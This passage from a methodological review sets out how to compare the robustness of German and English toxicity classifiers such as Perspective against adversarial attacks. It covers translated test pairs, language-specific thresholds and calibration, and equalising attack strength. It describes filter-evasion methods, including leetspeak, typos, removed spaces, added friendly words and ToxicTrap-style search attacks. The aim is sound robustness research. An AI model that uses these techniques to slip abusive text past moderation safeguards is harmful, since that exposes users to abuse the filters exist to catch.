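Here D is the German score drop minus the English score drop for a pair, and r is the German toxicity rating minus the English one. Researchers estimate a and b from all the pairs. The expected difference in score drop when both versions are equally toxic is a, so it measures the language gap. If the ratings are imprecise, the estimate of b will be too close to zero and the correction too weak. Researchers can report the results of both methods and see whether they agree.

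Comparing the two directions of translation gives an estimate of the effect of translation itself. If every original is English, then every German text is a translation, and a tester can't separate the effect of German from the effect of translation. XHATE-999 and Wunderlin's nine sentences both have this weakness. Suppose the true language gap is g, and translating a text adds t to its score drop. The German score drop will then exceed the English one by g + t in pairs with an English original, and by g − t in pairs with a German original. The average of the two differences is g, and half the gap between them is t. If the German score drop is larger by 0.10 in the first group and by 0.02 in the second, the language gap is 0.06 and the effect of translation is 0.04. The calculation assumes that translation has the same effect in both directions, which would not hold if the translator or translation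 system were worse in one direction. *Toxic Bias*, which found higher Perspective scores for German, also translated texts in both directions.

The last step is to attack a separate set of untranslated texts. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* uses this kind of control for Chinese, with exam questions originally written in Chinese. For a toxicity test, the native German comments should resemble the translated ones in topic, length and rated toxicity. If the attack lowers the scores of both by about the same amount, the translations are probably a fair substitute for comments originally written in German. If it doesn't, any result from the matched set applies only to translated German. A set of comments originally written in English provides the same check for the texts translated from German.

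### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation, starting from machine output | About 45 hours per 1,000 texts | Wording that follows the source; one person's sense of what is rude |
| Machine translation alone | Very little | Lost insults, some added ones, overly literal wording |
| Native writing in each language | Time to write or collect texts twice | Topics and harshness differ, and the texts don't form pairs |

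All three methods need ratings, which cost about as much as human translation. If five people rate both versions of 1,000 texts and spend 15 seconds on each version, the ratings take about 42 hours in total.

For English and German, human translation is worth the money. Skilled translators are easy to find, and producing and rating 1,000 pairs would take roughly 90 hours. Machine translation alone makes sense only for a set too large for people to edit, and even then native speakers should rate a random sample to estimate how many insults the translation has lost. A few hundred texts originally written in each language are enough for a rough check on the translations, but they can't replace the pairs.

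## Checking that scores mean the same in both languages before any attack

The two versions of a matched pair have the same meaning and toxicity, but a classifier may still score them differently before any attack. Perspective scored all nine of Wunderlin's clean sentences higher in German than in English, with averages of 0.90 and 0.81. A site using Coral's default threshold of 0.8 would flag eight of them in German and six in English. After the attack the two averages were almost equal, so nearly all of the difference in score drop was already present in the clean scores.

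If German texts start with higher toxicity scores than English ones, German can look easier to fool when testers measure the drop in score, and harder to fool when they count how many texts fall below a shared threshold. For example, if an attack brings every text down to about 0.50, a German sentence that starts at 0.90 drops by 0.40 and an English one that starts at 0.81 drops by 0.31, only because the German one started higher. Testers therefore need to compare the scores of the unaltered texts first.

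### Perspective's higher scores for German

AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reviewed 198 phrases in English, French and German and found an early sign of the problem. One harmless comment, in which the writer says he is a gay man, scored 0.30 in English, 0.71 in German and 0.05 in French.

The main evidence is *Toxic Bias*, a 2025 paper by Gianluca Nogara and five others, including Törnberg and Giordano. They collected Perspective's Toxicity scores for three sets of texts. The first is a random sample of 2,666,696 tweets posted between 2018 and 2021 in 11 European countries, including 733,451 from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The second contains 1,219,445 German and 1,453,450 Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The third contains summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia articles that exist in both English and German. They scored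 the first set in September 2022, around the time of Wunderlin's test, and the other two in late 2023.

| Texts | Median, German | Median, comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Random tweets | 0.075 (three German-speaking countries) | 0.023 (eight other countries) |
| Vaccine tweets | 0.132 | 0.026 (Italian tweets) |
| Vaccine tweets and their translations | 0.132 | 0.012 (English translations) |

The first two rows compare tweets by different people, and German speakers may simply have been ruder. To check this, Törnberg and Giordano translated the tweets into English with Argos Translate and scored the translations. In a random sample of 10,000 German tweets, the median difference in score between a tweet and its translation was +0.085. For Italian tweets it was close to zero (0.01 in the text, −0.006 in a figure caption). They then translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English and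 report similar results, without giving numbers.

Lee's *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool*, a university news article about the study, describes the gap as "8.5% higher". The gap is actually 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a typical tweet, that is a large relative difference, since half of the English translations scored 0.012 or less.

The gap has a large effect on moderation. Törnberg and Giordano counted how many of the 10,000 tweets a site would remove at each threshold using the German scores and using the English ones. They report that at 0.7 it would remove ten times more tweets with the German scores. Across all the thresholds they tried, the median increase was about 430 per cent for tweets and 410 per cent for users, or slightly more than five times as many removals. Lee gives "four times" as the result at the default threshold, but that figure comes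 from the median across thresholds.

The Wikipedia summaries also scored significantly higher in German than in English. Encyclopaedia articles are rarely abusive, so the gap isn't limited to heated arguments on Twitter.

Törnberg and Giordano also compared each German tweet's score with its gap, the German score minus the English one. The correlation was 0.9, and they concluded that Perspective overestimates the most toxic German tweets most. This would matter for attack tests, which use toxic texts. But part of the correlation comes from the calculation itself, because the German score is used to compute the gap. Even if the two scores were unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation would be 0.71. In Wunderlin's nine sentences, the gap has a correlation of 0.18 with the German score and −0.49 with the English score, so the direction of the trend depends on which score is used for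 sorting. Sorting the texts by human toxicity ratings would avoid this problem.

### Repeated scores

Two different texts should almost never get the same score to eight decimal places. But among the tweets from German-speaking countries, a few exact values make up more than 10 per cent of all scores. The tweets from the other countries do not show this pattern.

Törnberg and Giordano looked for the cause of the repeated scores in German tweets. Letters such as "ä" and "ü" are not responsible, because German tweets without them have the same peaks in their scores, while tweets from Sweden, where the alphabet also has extra letters, have none. The researchers also trained two simple models to predict from a tweet's words whether it would get one of the repeated scores, and neither did better than chance. According to Lee, they had wondered about words such as "die", German for "the", but no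 single word explained the scores.

That test left out every word that occurred in fewer than 1 per cent of the tweets, so it couldn't detect an effect of rare or unknown words. Wunderlin suspected such an effect when she found repeated Identity Attack scores after her attacks. Perspective may treat many unfamiliar German texts as the same input, or a later processing step may round different outputs to one value. Either explanation would point to a fault in the German model rather than to ruder German tweets, but the cause remains unknown.

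Repeated scores can distort an attack test. If a clean text shares its score with other texts, that score may depend little on its content, and a drop from it will be just as hard to interpret. Testers should save scores to full precision, count the values that several texts share, and report the results with and without those texts. Wunderlin's table gives only two decimals, so it can't be checked this way. S7 and S9 both score 0.95 in German, which may or may not be a coincidence.

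### Could translation explain the gap?

Törnberg and Giordano claim that their results "unequivocally demonstrate" a language bias, but machine translation may have softened the tweets. If Argos Translate dropped a German insult or turned it into something harmless, the English version deserved a lower score. Translation can affect Perspective's scores. *Should We Translate* (Kobellarz and Silva, 2022) studied comments translated from Portuguese into English and recommends keeping texts in their original language, even when comparing languages.

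The Italian tweets are meant to answer this objection, because a program that softens everything it translates into English should soften Italian too. But their median toxicity score was only 0.026, and no English score can be below zero, so the median difference could hardly have exceeded 0.026 however badly the program translated them. Argos Translate may also be better at Italian than at German.

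The check with Italian originals is a better test because the German and English versions were both machine translations of the same tweet, so any softening in translation should have affected both. Without the numbers, though, readers can't tell whether the gap was still about 0.085 or much smaller.

The Wikipedia summaries involved no machine translation, and they contain few insults that a translator could lose. However, an English and a German article on the same subject are different texts. Wunderlin's sentences partly address this problem because she translated them from English into German herself. Any softening in translation would have lowered the German scores, but all nine were higher than the English ones.

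Softening might therefore explain part of the 0.085 gap, but probably not all of it. None of these comparisons includes human toxicity ratings, so they can't show whether Perspective scores German too high or English too low.

The gap in Wunderlin's nine sentences is close to the gap in the tweets, which suggests that the same bias may cause both, but this could be a coincidence. The sentences are blunt insults from 2017 that score near the top of the scale, while most of the tweets score near the bottom, and Perspective scored the two sets about a year apart. The 0.09 for the sentences is also a mean, while the 0.085 for the tweets is a median. The median gap for the sentences is 0.10.

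Subtracting 0.09 from every German score would not solve the problem, because the gap between the German and English scores ranges from 0.02 for S1 and S8 to 0.21 for S9, where the translation may be harsher than the original. The gap may also shrink near the top of the scale, since a sentence that scores 0.90 in English can't score more than 0.10 higher in German.

### How a shared threshold creates a false gap

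Suppose a classifier scores every German text 0.10 higher than its English version. An attacker then alters only the toxic texts, which lowers each of their scores by 0.15 in both languages, so the classifier is equally robust in each. The invented scores below cover five toxic pairs and five harmless pairs.

| Pair | English, clean | English, attacked | German, clean | German, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
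| Toxic 1 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Toxic 2 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Toxic 3 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Toxic 4 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Toxic 5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Harmless 1 | 0.05 | – | 0.15 | – |
| Harmless 2 | 0.15 | – | 0.25 | – |
| Harmless 3 | 0.30 | – | 0.40 | – |
| Harmless 4 | 0.62 | – | 0.72 | – |
| Harmless 5 | 0.70 | – | 0.80 | – |

With a threshold of 0.70 for both languages, the site flags all five toxic texts in each language before the attack. After the attack, it flags one in English and four in German. The attack success rate is therefore 80 per cent in English and 20 per cent in German, so German seems far more robust. The site also wrongly flags two harmless texts in German, compared with one in English.

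### A threshold for each language

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a classifier flags. In the example, thresholds of 0.70 in English and 0.80 in German give a false-positive rate of one in five in both languages. These thresholds also remove the false gap in the attack success rate, which is then 80 per cent in both.

With real data, a tester can set the thresholds in five steps:

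1. Collect comments originally written in each language, from the same kind of source, and have native speakers pick out the harmless ones.
2. Score all the harmless comments with the classifier.
3. Choose a false-positive rate, such as 2 per cent.
4. For each language, find the score that 2 per cent of the harmless comments reach or exceed, and use it as the threshold.
5. Check both thresholds on a fresh set of harmless comments, then keep them fixed throughout the attack test.

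The comments should be originally written in each language, because translation can change their scores and so distort the thresholds used in the test. The samples also need to be large. If 2 per cent of 1,000 harmless comments exceed the threshold, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 3 per cent. With 5,000 comments, the range narrows to about 1.6 to 2.4 per cent. If many comments share the same score, it can be impossible to hit the chosen rate exactly, because moving the threshold past that score changes the verdict on all of them at once.

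Weber, Huber and colleagues (2025) show in *Digital Guardians* how much the threshold matters for German. They tested Perspective on 1,592 reader comments from German newspapers, which moderators and other experts had labelled by hand. They defined hate speech broadly, including insults and vulgar language. They counted a comment as flagged if any of Perspective's scores, not just Toxicity, exceeded the threshold. The counts for the two lower thresholds follow from the precision and recall they report.

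| Threshold | Flagged, of 329 hateful comments | Flagged, of 1,263 other comments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 154 | about 187 |
| 0.5 | 91 | about 64 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.8, Perspective missed 323 of the 329 hateful comments, so an attack success rate would rest on six texts. At 0.5, the false-positive rate is about 5 per cent, and Perspective detects 91 hateful comments that can be used in the test.

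German scores can be higher than English ones and still fall below 0.8, so these results don't necessarily contradict *Toxic Bias*. Perspective may also score harmless German comments too high and hateful ones too low. Weber and colleagues tested the version from June 2024, so Jigsaw could have changed the model as well.

Their study also shows two ways the procedure can go wrong. When they didn't set Perspective's language to German, it returned errors for some comments, including some in dialect, and these counted as "not hate speech". Setting the language fixed this. The labels were a bigger problem. Weber and colleagues asked three people to review 313 labels that differed from GPT-4o's, and changed 137 of them from "not hate speech" to "hate speech". Those 137 comments made up about 11 per cent of all the comments originally labelled "not hate speech". A tester who aimed for a 5 per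 cent false-positive rate on the original labels would set the threshold too high, because many of the top-scoring "harmless" comments would actually be abusive.

The German public broadcasting dataset in *Mapping Toxic Comments Across Demographics* (Fillies, 2025) is another possible source of native comments. It shows that younger and older users write different kinds of toxic comments, so the English and German samples should come from audiences of similar age.

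### Comparing rankings

Testers can also avoid thresholds by checking how well the classifier ranks toxic texts above harmless ones. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that every toxic text outranks every harmless one, and random scores would give 0.5.

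In the invented example, all five clean toxic texts score higher than all five harmless ones, so the AUC is 1. Pairing each toxic text with each harmless one gives 25 pairs per language. After the attack, the toxic text scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUC falls to 19/25 = 0.76. The AUC is the same in English and German because adding 0.10 to every German score doesn't change their order. More complicated distortions don't affect the AUC either, as long as they keep the texts of each language in the same order. The tester has to calculate the AUC separately for each language, because the gap between German and English scores would affect an AUC calculated on both together.

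Wunderlin cites a test of this kind by Perspective's developers, who disguised letters in English comments. The AUC of their newest model fell from 0.861 on clean comments to 0.587 when each letter had a 50 per cent chance of being replaced. The second figure is not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and AUC doesn't depend on any threshold.

The AUC gives equal weight to every comparison between a toxic and a harmless text, even when the harmless text scores so low that no site would flag it. Two classifiers can therefore have the same AUC but miss very different numbers of toxic comments at a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, so it makes sense to report the AUC alongside results at the language-specific thresholds.

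### Calibration against human ratings

Calibration makes score drops comparable between the two languages, which neither of these methods does. It converts each score into the share of readers who would call a text with that score toxic. Without it, a drop from 0.90 to 0.70 in German may mean something different from a drop from 0.80 to 0.60 in English.

To calibrate the scores, several native speakers of each language judge whether unaltered comments in that language are toxic. Each sample should include enough comments from every part of the score range. For each language, the tester then fits a curve that gives the share of "toxic" judgements at each score. If about 60 per cent of readers judge English comments that score 0.72 and German comments that score 0.82 to be toxic, both scores become 0.60 on the new scale. The tester uses the same curves to convert the scores of the attacked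 texts, then compares the drops in the two languages on the new scale.

The curves must come from clean texts only. Readers can still recognise a disguised insult, so including attacked texts would link low scores with high toxicity and hide the attack's effect. A converted score for an attacked text therefore describes how readers would judge clean texts with the same score, not the attacked text itself.

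Different standards among the German and English raters would distort the curves, so bilingual raters are useful here too.

The nine sentences are not enough for any of these corrections. They include no harmless texts, so they can't provide a false-positive rate or an AUC, and Wunderlin reports no human ratings to calibrate against. A researcher who repeats the comparison with another classifier will have to measure the clean-score gap again. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) note in *Biases in Toxicity Detection Models*, a short version of the *Toxic Bias* study, that they didn't check whether detectors based on other language models have the same bias. Thresholds and calibration curves also apply only to the version of the classifier that produced the scores, so an unannounced update during a test can make them invalid.

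## Making the attack equally strong in both languages

Even if scores mean the same in both languages, an attack may change the German version of a pair more than the English one. Wunderlin applied the same rules to every text, such as removing all spaces or replacing certain letters with digits. If a rule damages German spelling more, the German classifier gets a harder test, and the result looks like a language gap.

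Testers have to judge an attack's strength without the classifier, either from the text (how many letters change, and in which words) or from how well people can still read it. If they instead adjusted the attack until the classifier's scores fell equally in both languages, they would remove the difference they are trying to measure.

### Why one rule has different effects

German words tend to be longer than English ones. The nine German sentences average 5.2 letters per word (452 letters in 87 words), and the English ones average 4.8 (387 letters in 80 words). A rule that puts one typo in every word therefore changes a smaller share of the letters in German. Compounds widen the difference, since "climate change" gets two typos and "Klimawandel" only one.

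*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents MulTypo, a carefully built program that imitates human typing errors in 12 languages using each language's keyboard layout. It sets the number of typos by the number of words, so it too can put more typos per letter into one language than another. At 40 typos per 100 words, the nine English sentences would get about 8.3 typos per 100 letters and the German ones about 7.7.

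German compounds also change the effect of adding or removing spaces. A space at the join of "Schwachkopf" (moron) leaves "schwach" (weak) and "Kopf" (head), two common words that aren't insults, while a space inside "moron" leaves fragments. Removing spaces might do less harm in German than in English, because German classifiers are trained on many compounds. But it still cut the number of Wunderlin's 2,550 texts that HateMonitors flagged from 454 to 23, although HateMonitors splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces.

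All of her attacks also put the text in lower case and delete the punctuation. German capitalises every noun, so lower-casing changes more German words. In the nine pairs, 24 German words start with a capital letter, compared with 11 English ones. For example, "Idiot" and "Schwachkopf" lose their capitals, while "idiot" and "moron" stay the same. A case-sensitive classifier may not recognise the altered German nouns. HateMonitors converts all text to lower case, so the lost capitals don't affect it, but Jigsaw hasn't published how Perspective prepares text. Testers can measure this effect by scoring a version of each text that has only been put in lower case and stripped of punctuation.

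Umlauts cause smaller differences. A rule written for the English alphabet changes "a" and "o" but leaves "ä" and "ö" alone, and a program that simulates typos on an English keyboard never produces "ü". Spelling conventions also matter, since a rule that replaces "s" changes two more letters in the Swiss "Scheiss" than in the German "Scheiß".

Another difference comes from the tokenizer, the part of a classifier that cuts text into pieces. If developers built its vocabulary mostly from English text, it may cut even correctly spelt German words into several pieces, so the same typo can have a different effect in German than in English. Where the tokenizer is public, testers can count the pieces before and after the attack. They should report these counts but not equalise them, because a tokenizer that handles altered German poorly is a weakness of the classifier and therefore part of the language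 gap.

Some services detect a text's language automatically. Missing spaces make this harder, so a service may process a German sentence as if it were in another language. Wunderlin doesn't mention a language setting when she describes her requests to Perspective, so wrong detection could explain some of her results. Testers can avoid this problem by setting the language in every request.

Finally, "Liebe" and "love" may not be equally friendly words. "Love" is both a noun and a verb, while "Liebe" is a noun and also a way to begin a letter ("Dear"). Wunderlin also kept the capital letter in "Liebe", although the rest of the text was in lower case. A fairer test would average the results for several words in each language that native speakers rate as equally friendly. It would also include a neutral word, such as "table" or "Tisch", to show how much of the drop comes from friendliness and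 how much from adding any word.

### A worked example with five letters

The leetspeak attack in the thesis replaces only the letters a, e, i, o and s. Published letter frequencies give the share of letters it changes in typical text.

| Letter | English (per cent) | German (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 8.167 | 6.516 |
| e | 12.702 | 16.396 |
| i | 6.966 | 6.550 |
| o | 7.507 | 2.594 |
| s | 6.327 | 7.270 |
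| Total | 41.669 | 39.326 |

The rule changes about 42 per cent of the letters in English and 39 per cent in German. German has far fewer o's, but its many e's make up for most of the difference. If the rule also replaced "ä" and "ö", the German share would be about 40 per cent.

By this measure the attack is almost equally strong in both languages, but the shares don't show which words it changes. In S6, "It's stupid and wrong", the attack replaces 6 of 17 letters, or 35 per cent. In the German version, "Es ist dumm und falsch", it replaces 6 of 18, or 33 per cent. It changes two letters in "stupid" but none in "dumm", which contains none of the five letters it replaces. The English classifier therefore has to recognise a disguised insult, while the German one gets the insult in its normal spelling.

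Across the nine pairs, the rule leaves 2 of the 80 English words unchanged ("Trump" both times) and 13 of the 87 German ones, including "dumm" three times. Wunderlin noticed that some of the few texts Perspective still flagged after this attack also contained an unchanged, politically charged word such as "Trump" or "LGBTQ", although neither word scored particularly high on its own.

Even with equal shares, people may also find one version easier to read, or one classifier may have been trained on more disguised words. For a fairer comparison, testers can count changes inside the insult separately from changes in the rest of the sentence.

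### The severity test

Wunderlin tested whether a stronger attack lowers the score more, using one German comment that annotators had marked as both sexist and racist. The comment treats "GENDER" as an acronym for a phrase meaning "The Biggest Achievable Minor Stupidity Of A Race". Its Identity Attack score was 0.951 before any changes. She altered the comment with three attacks at three levels, starting with likely keywords.

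| Attack | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leetspeak | 0.966 | 0.609 | 0.331 |
| Typos | 0.959 | 0.680 | 0.914 |
| Inserted spaces | 0.966 | 0.865 | 0.865 |

Only leetspeak lowered the score further at each level. Its medium and heavy versions both fell below her threshold of 0.65, although she writes that only the heavy version did.

Which word is misspelled can matter more than the number of typos. The light and medium versions differ only in the word "Rasse" (race), and misspelling it lowered the score from 0.959 to 0.680. The heavy version contains the same misspelling and many more, yet it scored 0.914. A tester who matched two languages by the number of typos could therefore get very different drops in score by chance.

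This is a single comment, as Wunderlin acknowledges, and she didn't test an English version. All the altered versions were also in lower case, which hides the acronym's initials, and she had no version changed only to lower case for comparison.

### Scores that ignore the text

In the main experiment, adding the single word "Liebe" had a much larger effect than most of these changes. It lowered the Identity Attack scores of about 1,600 texts without spaces by 0.6 to 0.7, usually from exactly 0.702169 to exactly 0.070573.

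These look like fallback scores, which a classifier gives when it can't recognise anything in a text. The texts came from three datasets and included both hateful and harmless comments, so their scores would have differed, as they did before the attack, if Perspective had still recognised their content. "Liebe" also had little or no effect on many texts outside the cluster, although a friendly word should have lowered their scores too.

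The lower value, 0.070573, was also common among the leetspeak texts and the texts with spaces between all letters, to which Wunderlin had added no friendly word. "Liebe" may therefore have lowered the scores for a reason unrelated to its meaning. Perspective may have given 0.702169 to texts made of one unknown string and 0.070573 to texts made of several. Adding a neutral word would have tested this, but the thesis has no such control.

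Perspective's design may explain the fallback. Wunderlin cites a 2021 study by Rieder and Skop, who report that one version used GloVe, which represents each known word as a list of numbers. Like the word-based classifiers of 2018, such a model usually needs a shared placeholder for unknown words. Whether the German model still worked this way in 2022 is unknown.

Wunderlin saw no fallback value among the Toxicity scores of the nine German sentences. If 60 per cent of attacked texts had shared one, as in the main experiment, it would almost certainly have shown up, but a sample of nine could easily miss a value that only 10 per cent of texts share. The English scores from 2018 look suspicious, because four of the nine attacked sentences scored 0.37 and another four scored 0.35. By 2022 the attacked English scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.64, so an earlier English fallback may have disappeared.

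When all attacked texts end at the same fallback score, the size of the drop is misleading because it varies only with the clean score. A small change to the threshold can also change the verdicts. Perspective flagged every text that scored 0.702169 at a threshold of 0.65, but it would have flagged none of them at 0.71, and "Liebe" would then have had no further effect on the verdicts. Testers should report the share of texts that end at a fallback score in each language, separately from the average drop for the other texts.

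### Fixed attacks and attacks that search

A fixed attack changes the text without using the classifier's output. It measures how well the classifier handles one kind of disguise, such as missing spaces, from a user who knows nothing about the model. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) lowered the performance of several classifiers with fixed attacks that changed characters or added distracting words. One of its models resisted character changes better, while another did well against distracting words. The gap between German and English can likewise depend on the kind of attack.

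A search attack tries many changes on each text, checks the classifier's response and keeps the changes that work. It tests whether any disguise within set limits can fool the classifier. Because the search looks for weak points in each classifier, the comparison depends less on whether one rule suits German or English better, but the two searches need equal resources.

*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2023) describes ToxicTrap, a family of search attacks tested on English classifiers. The attacks start only from toxic texts that the classifier flags correctly. The recommended version ranks the words by how much each affects the classifier's output, then replaces them one at a time with misspellings or synonyms. It stops when the classifier classifies the text as harmless or the attack reaches its limits. The attack may change at most 10 per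 cent of the words, each replacement must be the same part of speech, and the new text must stay close in meaning to the original, as measured automatically.

The table compares this one-word-at-a-time search with two broader searches on two classifiers, one for tweets and one for Wikipedia comments. A query is one request to the classifier.

| Search method | Tweets: queries per text | Tweets: success rate | Wikipedia: queries per text | Wikipedia: success rate |
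|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 48 | 72% | 48 | 99% |
| Several candidate texts at once | 442 | 90% | 659 | 99.7% |
| Evolving a group of texts | 1,026 | 80% | 846 | 93% |

On tweets, the second method used about nine times as many queries as the first and had a success rate 18 percentage points higher against the same classifier. If a tester used the first method in German and the second in English, this gap would look like a difference between the languages.

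The number of replacement words available matters just as much. When Bespalov and colleagues allowed only synonyms, the attack succeeded on 34 per cent of the tweets with five candidates per word and on 67 per cent with 20. A German synonym resource with fewer entries would weaken the German attack and make the German classifier look more robust.

Limits on the share of changed words also work differently in short texts. The recommended attack changed about 19 per cent of the words in the tweets on average, despite a limit of 10 per cent. This is probably because a single word can be a fifth of a short tweet. The limit would have a similar effect in German and English only if the texts had about the same number of words.

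*White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German* (Khan, Shahid and Singh, 2022) describes attacks on two classifiers built on a German language model. The attacks used the classifiers' internal attention scores, which an outside user can't see, to choose which words to change. The character attack misspelt those words. The simpler word attack replaced them with a language model's suggestions or inserted suggestions next to them, and the stricter version also required a similar meaning and the same part of speech.

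| Attack | HASOC 2019 | GermEval 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Word changes, simpler version | 8.49% | 60.3% |
| Word changes, stricter version | 4.03% | 49.8% |
| Character changes | 73.1% | 93.5% |

The success rates for word changes differ greatly between the two datasets, even though both are in German. The GermEval classifier was less accurate on clean text (69 per cent, against 84 per cent for HASOC), which may have made it easier to fool. Khan and colleagues don't say whether they attacked only hateful texts, and some of their examples look harmless. Their success rates may therefore include harmless texts that the classifier flagged only after the attack.

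Khan and colleagues' 73 and 93.5 per cent for German should not be compared with ToxicTrap's 72 and 99 per cent for English, because the attacks had different access to the model and different limits on changes. Khan and colleagues also took their minimum for similarity in meaning (0.9363) from earlier work on other attacks, while ToxicTrap used 0.84 on a different measure. Even the same minimum could be stricter in one language than in the other, so testers should have bilingual readers check the altered texts that pass it.

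The German and English searches should have the same maximum number of queries, the same kind of access to the classifier, the same number of candidates per word and the same limits on changes. Testers should also report how many queries each success took, because a classifier can make an attack need more queries even when the attack still succeeds. When Bespalov and colleagues trained the tweet classifier on texts from several other attacks, ToxicTrap's success rate fell from 72 to 6 per cent, and the average number of queries rose from 48 to 78.

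### Removing invalid attacks

A search attack can succeed by removing the abuse. In an English example from *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025), an attack changed "incompetent idiots" to "capable geeks". The classifier correctly labelled the new sentence harmless, but the result still counted as a successful attack.

The researchers collected 936,742 attacked texts from 25 versions of search attacks and filtered them in four steps. Removing duplicates left 475,248, and a grammar checker reduced these to 425,048. A model trained to recognise unnatural wording left 401,782. Finally, two models checked whether the texts were still toxic, which left 264,672, 28 per cent of the original total.

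Human annotators rated random samples of 200 texts from each stage. They judged 88.5 per cent of the unfiltered texts toxic and 79.6 per cent natural. After filtering, these figures were 94.2 and 86.0 per cent. With samples of this size, each figure has a margin of error of roughly three to six percentage points, so the improvement is somewhat uncertain.

Invalid texts can create a false language gap, or hide a real one, if they are more common in one language. Suppose an attack appears to succeed on 80 of 100 texts in each language, but readers find that 8 of the English successes and 24 of the German ones are no longer toxic. That leaves 72 valid successes in English and 56 in German.

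The automatic filters from *TaeBench* would be hard to use fairly here because they were made for English, and German replacements would make different mistakes. The toxicity filter may also discard successful attacks as harmless, because a toxic text that fools the tested classifier may fool the filter too.

Zhu and colleagues also used their collection to attack other classifiers, without running a new search on each. OpenAI's moderation service missed 22 per cent of the texts based on Wikipedia comments and 36 per cent of those based on tweets. These figures include texts that the service might have missed even before the attack, so they aren't attack success rates as defined earlier. Reusing attacks this way saves time, but it would be risky for comparing languages, because attacks developed on an English classifier may work better against classifiers that resemble it.

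### Checking with native readers

Human readers are the best common measure of strength. Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language whether the typos in sentences looked natural. English readers judged MulTypo's typos natural in 10.00 of 15 sentences on average, and German readers in 8.93. For random typos that ignored the keyboard, the averages were 4.79 in English and 5.27 in German. Language models also performed better with MulTypo's errors than with the random ones, so the effect of typos depends on their kind as well as their number.

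Natural typos matter for studying accidental errors, but abusive users don't need to make their disguises look accidental. For a toxicity test, readers should judge whether they can understand the attacked text and whether it is still abusive. The check has five steps:

1. On a separate set of pairs, native readers of each language rewrite attacked texts in normal spelling. Testers record how many words they get right and how long they take.
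2. If one language is harder to read, testers reduce the number of changes there until the results are similar, then fix the settings for both languages.
3. Testers apply the attack to the main set. Several new readers per language rate how legible each attacked text is and how toxic it is, using the same toxicity scale as for the clean texts.
4. Testers drop a pair if either version is illegible or its toxicity rating has fallen by more than a limit fixed in advance.
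5. They report how many pairs they dropped, and how often the English or the German version was the reason.

The time in step 1 matters because readers may recover every word in both languages but need longer in one. Readers shouldn't see the clean version first, since even a badly garbled insult is easy to recognise once they have seen the original. In *TaeBench*, the annotators could look at the original text when they judged naturalness. The same access would make a legibility test too easy.

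Zhu and colleagues had three annotators judge each text and a fourth settle disagreements, which would work here too. The readers shouldn't know the classifier's scores, so that a surprising result can't influence which pairs they keep. With fixed attacks, they can finish judging before the classifier scores any texts. Search attacks use the classifier's scores to create their texts, so readers have to check these afterwards.

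If the German version fails much more often than the English one, dropping pairs will leave mostly those with insults that are easy to recognise in German. Testers should then weaken the German attack and start again with new pairs.

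## Measuring the effect and deciding whether the gap is real

Once readers have approved the attacked texts, a tester has four scores for each pair, one clean and one attacked in each language. The tester can measure robustness from these scores in several ways, which sometimes give different results. For Wunderlin's nine sentences, one measure makes German look weaker, another makes English look weaker, and a third shows no difference. With so few sentences, any of these results could be due to chance.

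### Five measures

In the formulas below, c is a text's clean score, a is its score after the attack, and t is the threshold.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score drop | c − a | How far does the attack lower the score? |
| Score after the attack | a | How high does the disguised text still score? |
| Attack success rate | toxic texts with c ≥ t and a < t ÷ toxic texts with c ≥ t | How much of the abuse that a site normally catches now gets through? |
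| Accuracy under attack | correct verdicts after the attack ÷ all texts | How often is the site's verdict right while people use the attack? |
| Effective robustness | accuracy under attack − the accuracy expected from clean accuracy | Does the classifier hold up better than others that are equally accurate on clean text? |

The first two measures need no threshold, so they suit a researcher who doesn't know how sites will use the classifier. But both depend on the scale of the scores, which can differ between languages.

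The next two measures count verdicts. Unlike the attack success rate, accuracy under attack also counts as errors the toxic texts that the classifier missed before the attack and any harmless texts that it wrongly flags. Attackers have no reason to disguise harmless comments, so testers should leave those unaltered. In a set of only toxic texts, such as the nine sentences, accuracy under attack is the share that the classifier still flags.

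Studies define "attack success rate" differently. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) counts only texts that the classifier got right before the attack, so that clean accuracy doesn't distort the result. The formula in the table does the same. *TextDecepter* (2020) subtracts the accuracy after the attack from the accuracy before it. At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective flagged eight of the nine English sentences before the attack and none after it. The success rate is therefore 100 per cent (8 out of 8) by the first formula and 89 per cent (8 out of 9) by the second.

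"Adversarial accuracy" causes similar confusion. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) defines it as 100 minus the attack success rate. If a classifier catches 90 of 100 toxic comments when clean and 45 after an attack, the success rate as defined in the table is 50 per cent, so the adversarial accuracy is also 50 per cent, not 45. The paper also notes that researchers had no established protocol for testing the robustness of text classifiers. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly.

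### Adjusting for clean accuracy

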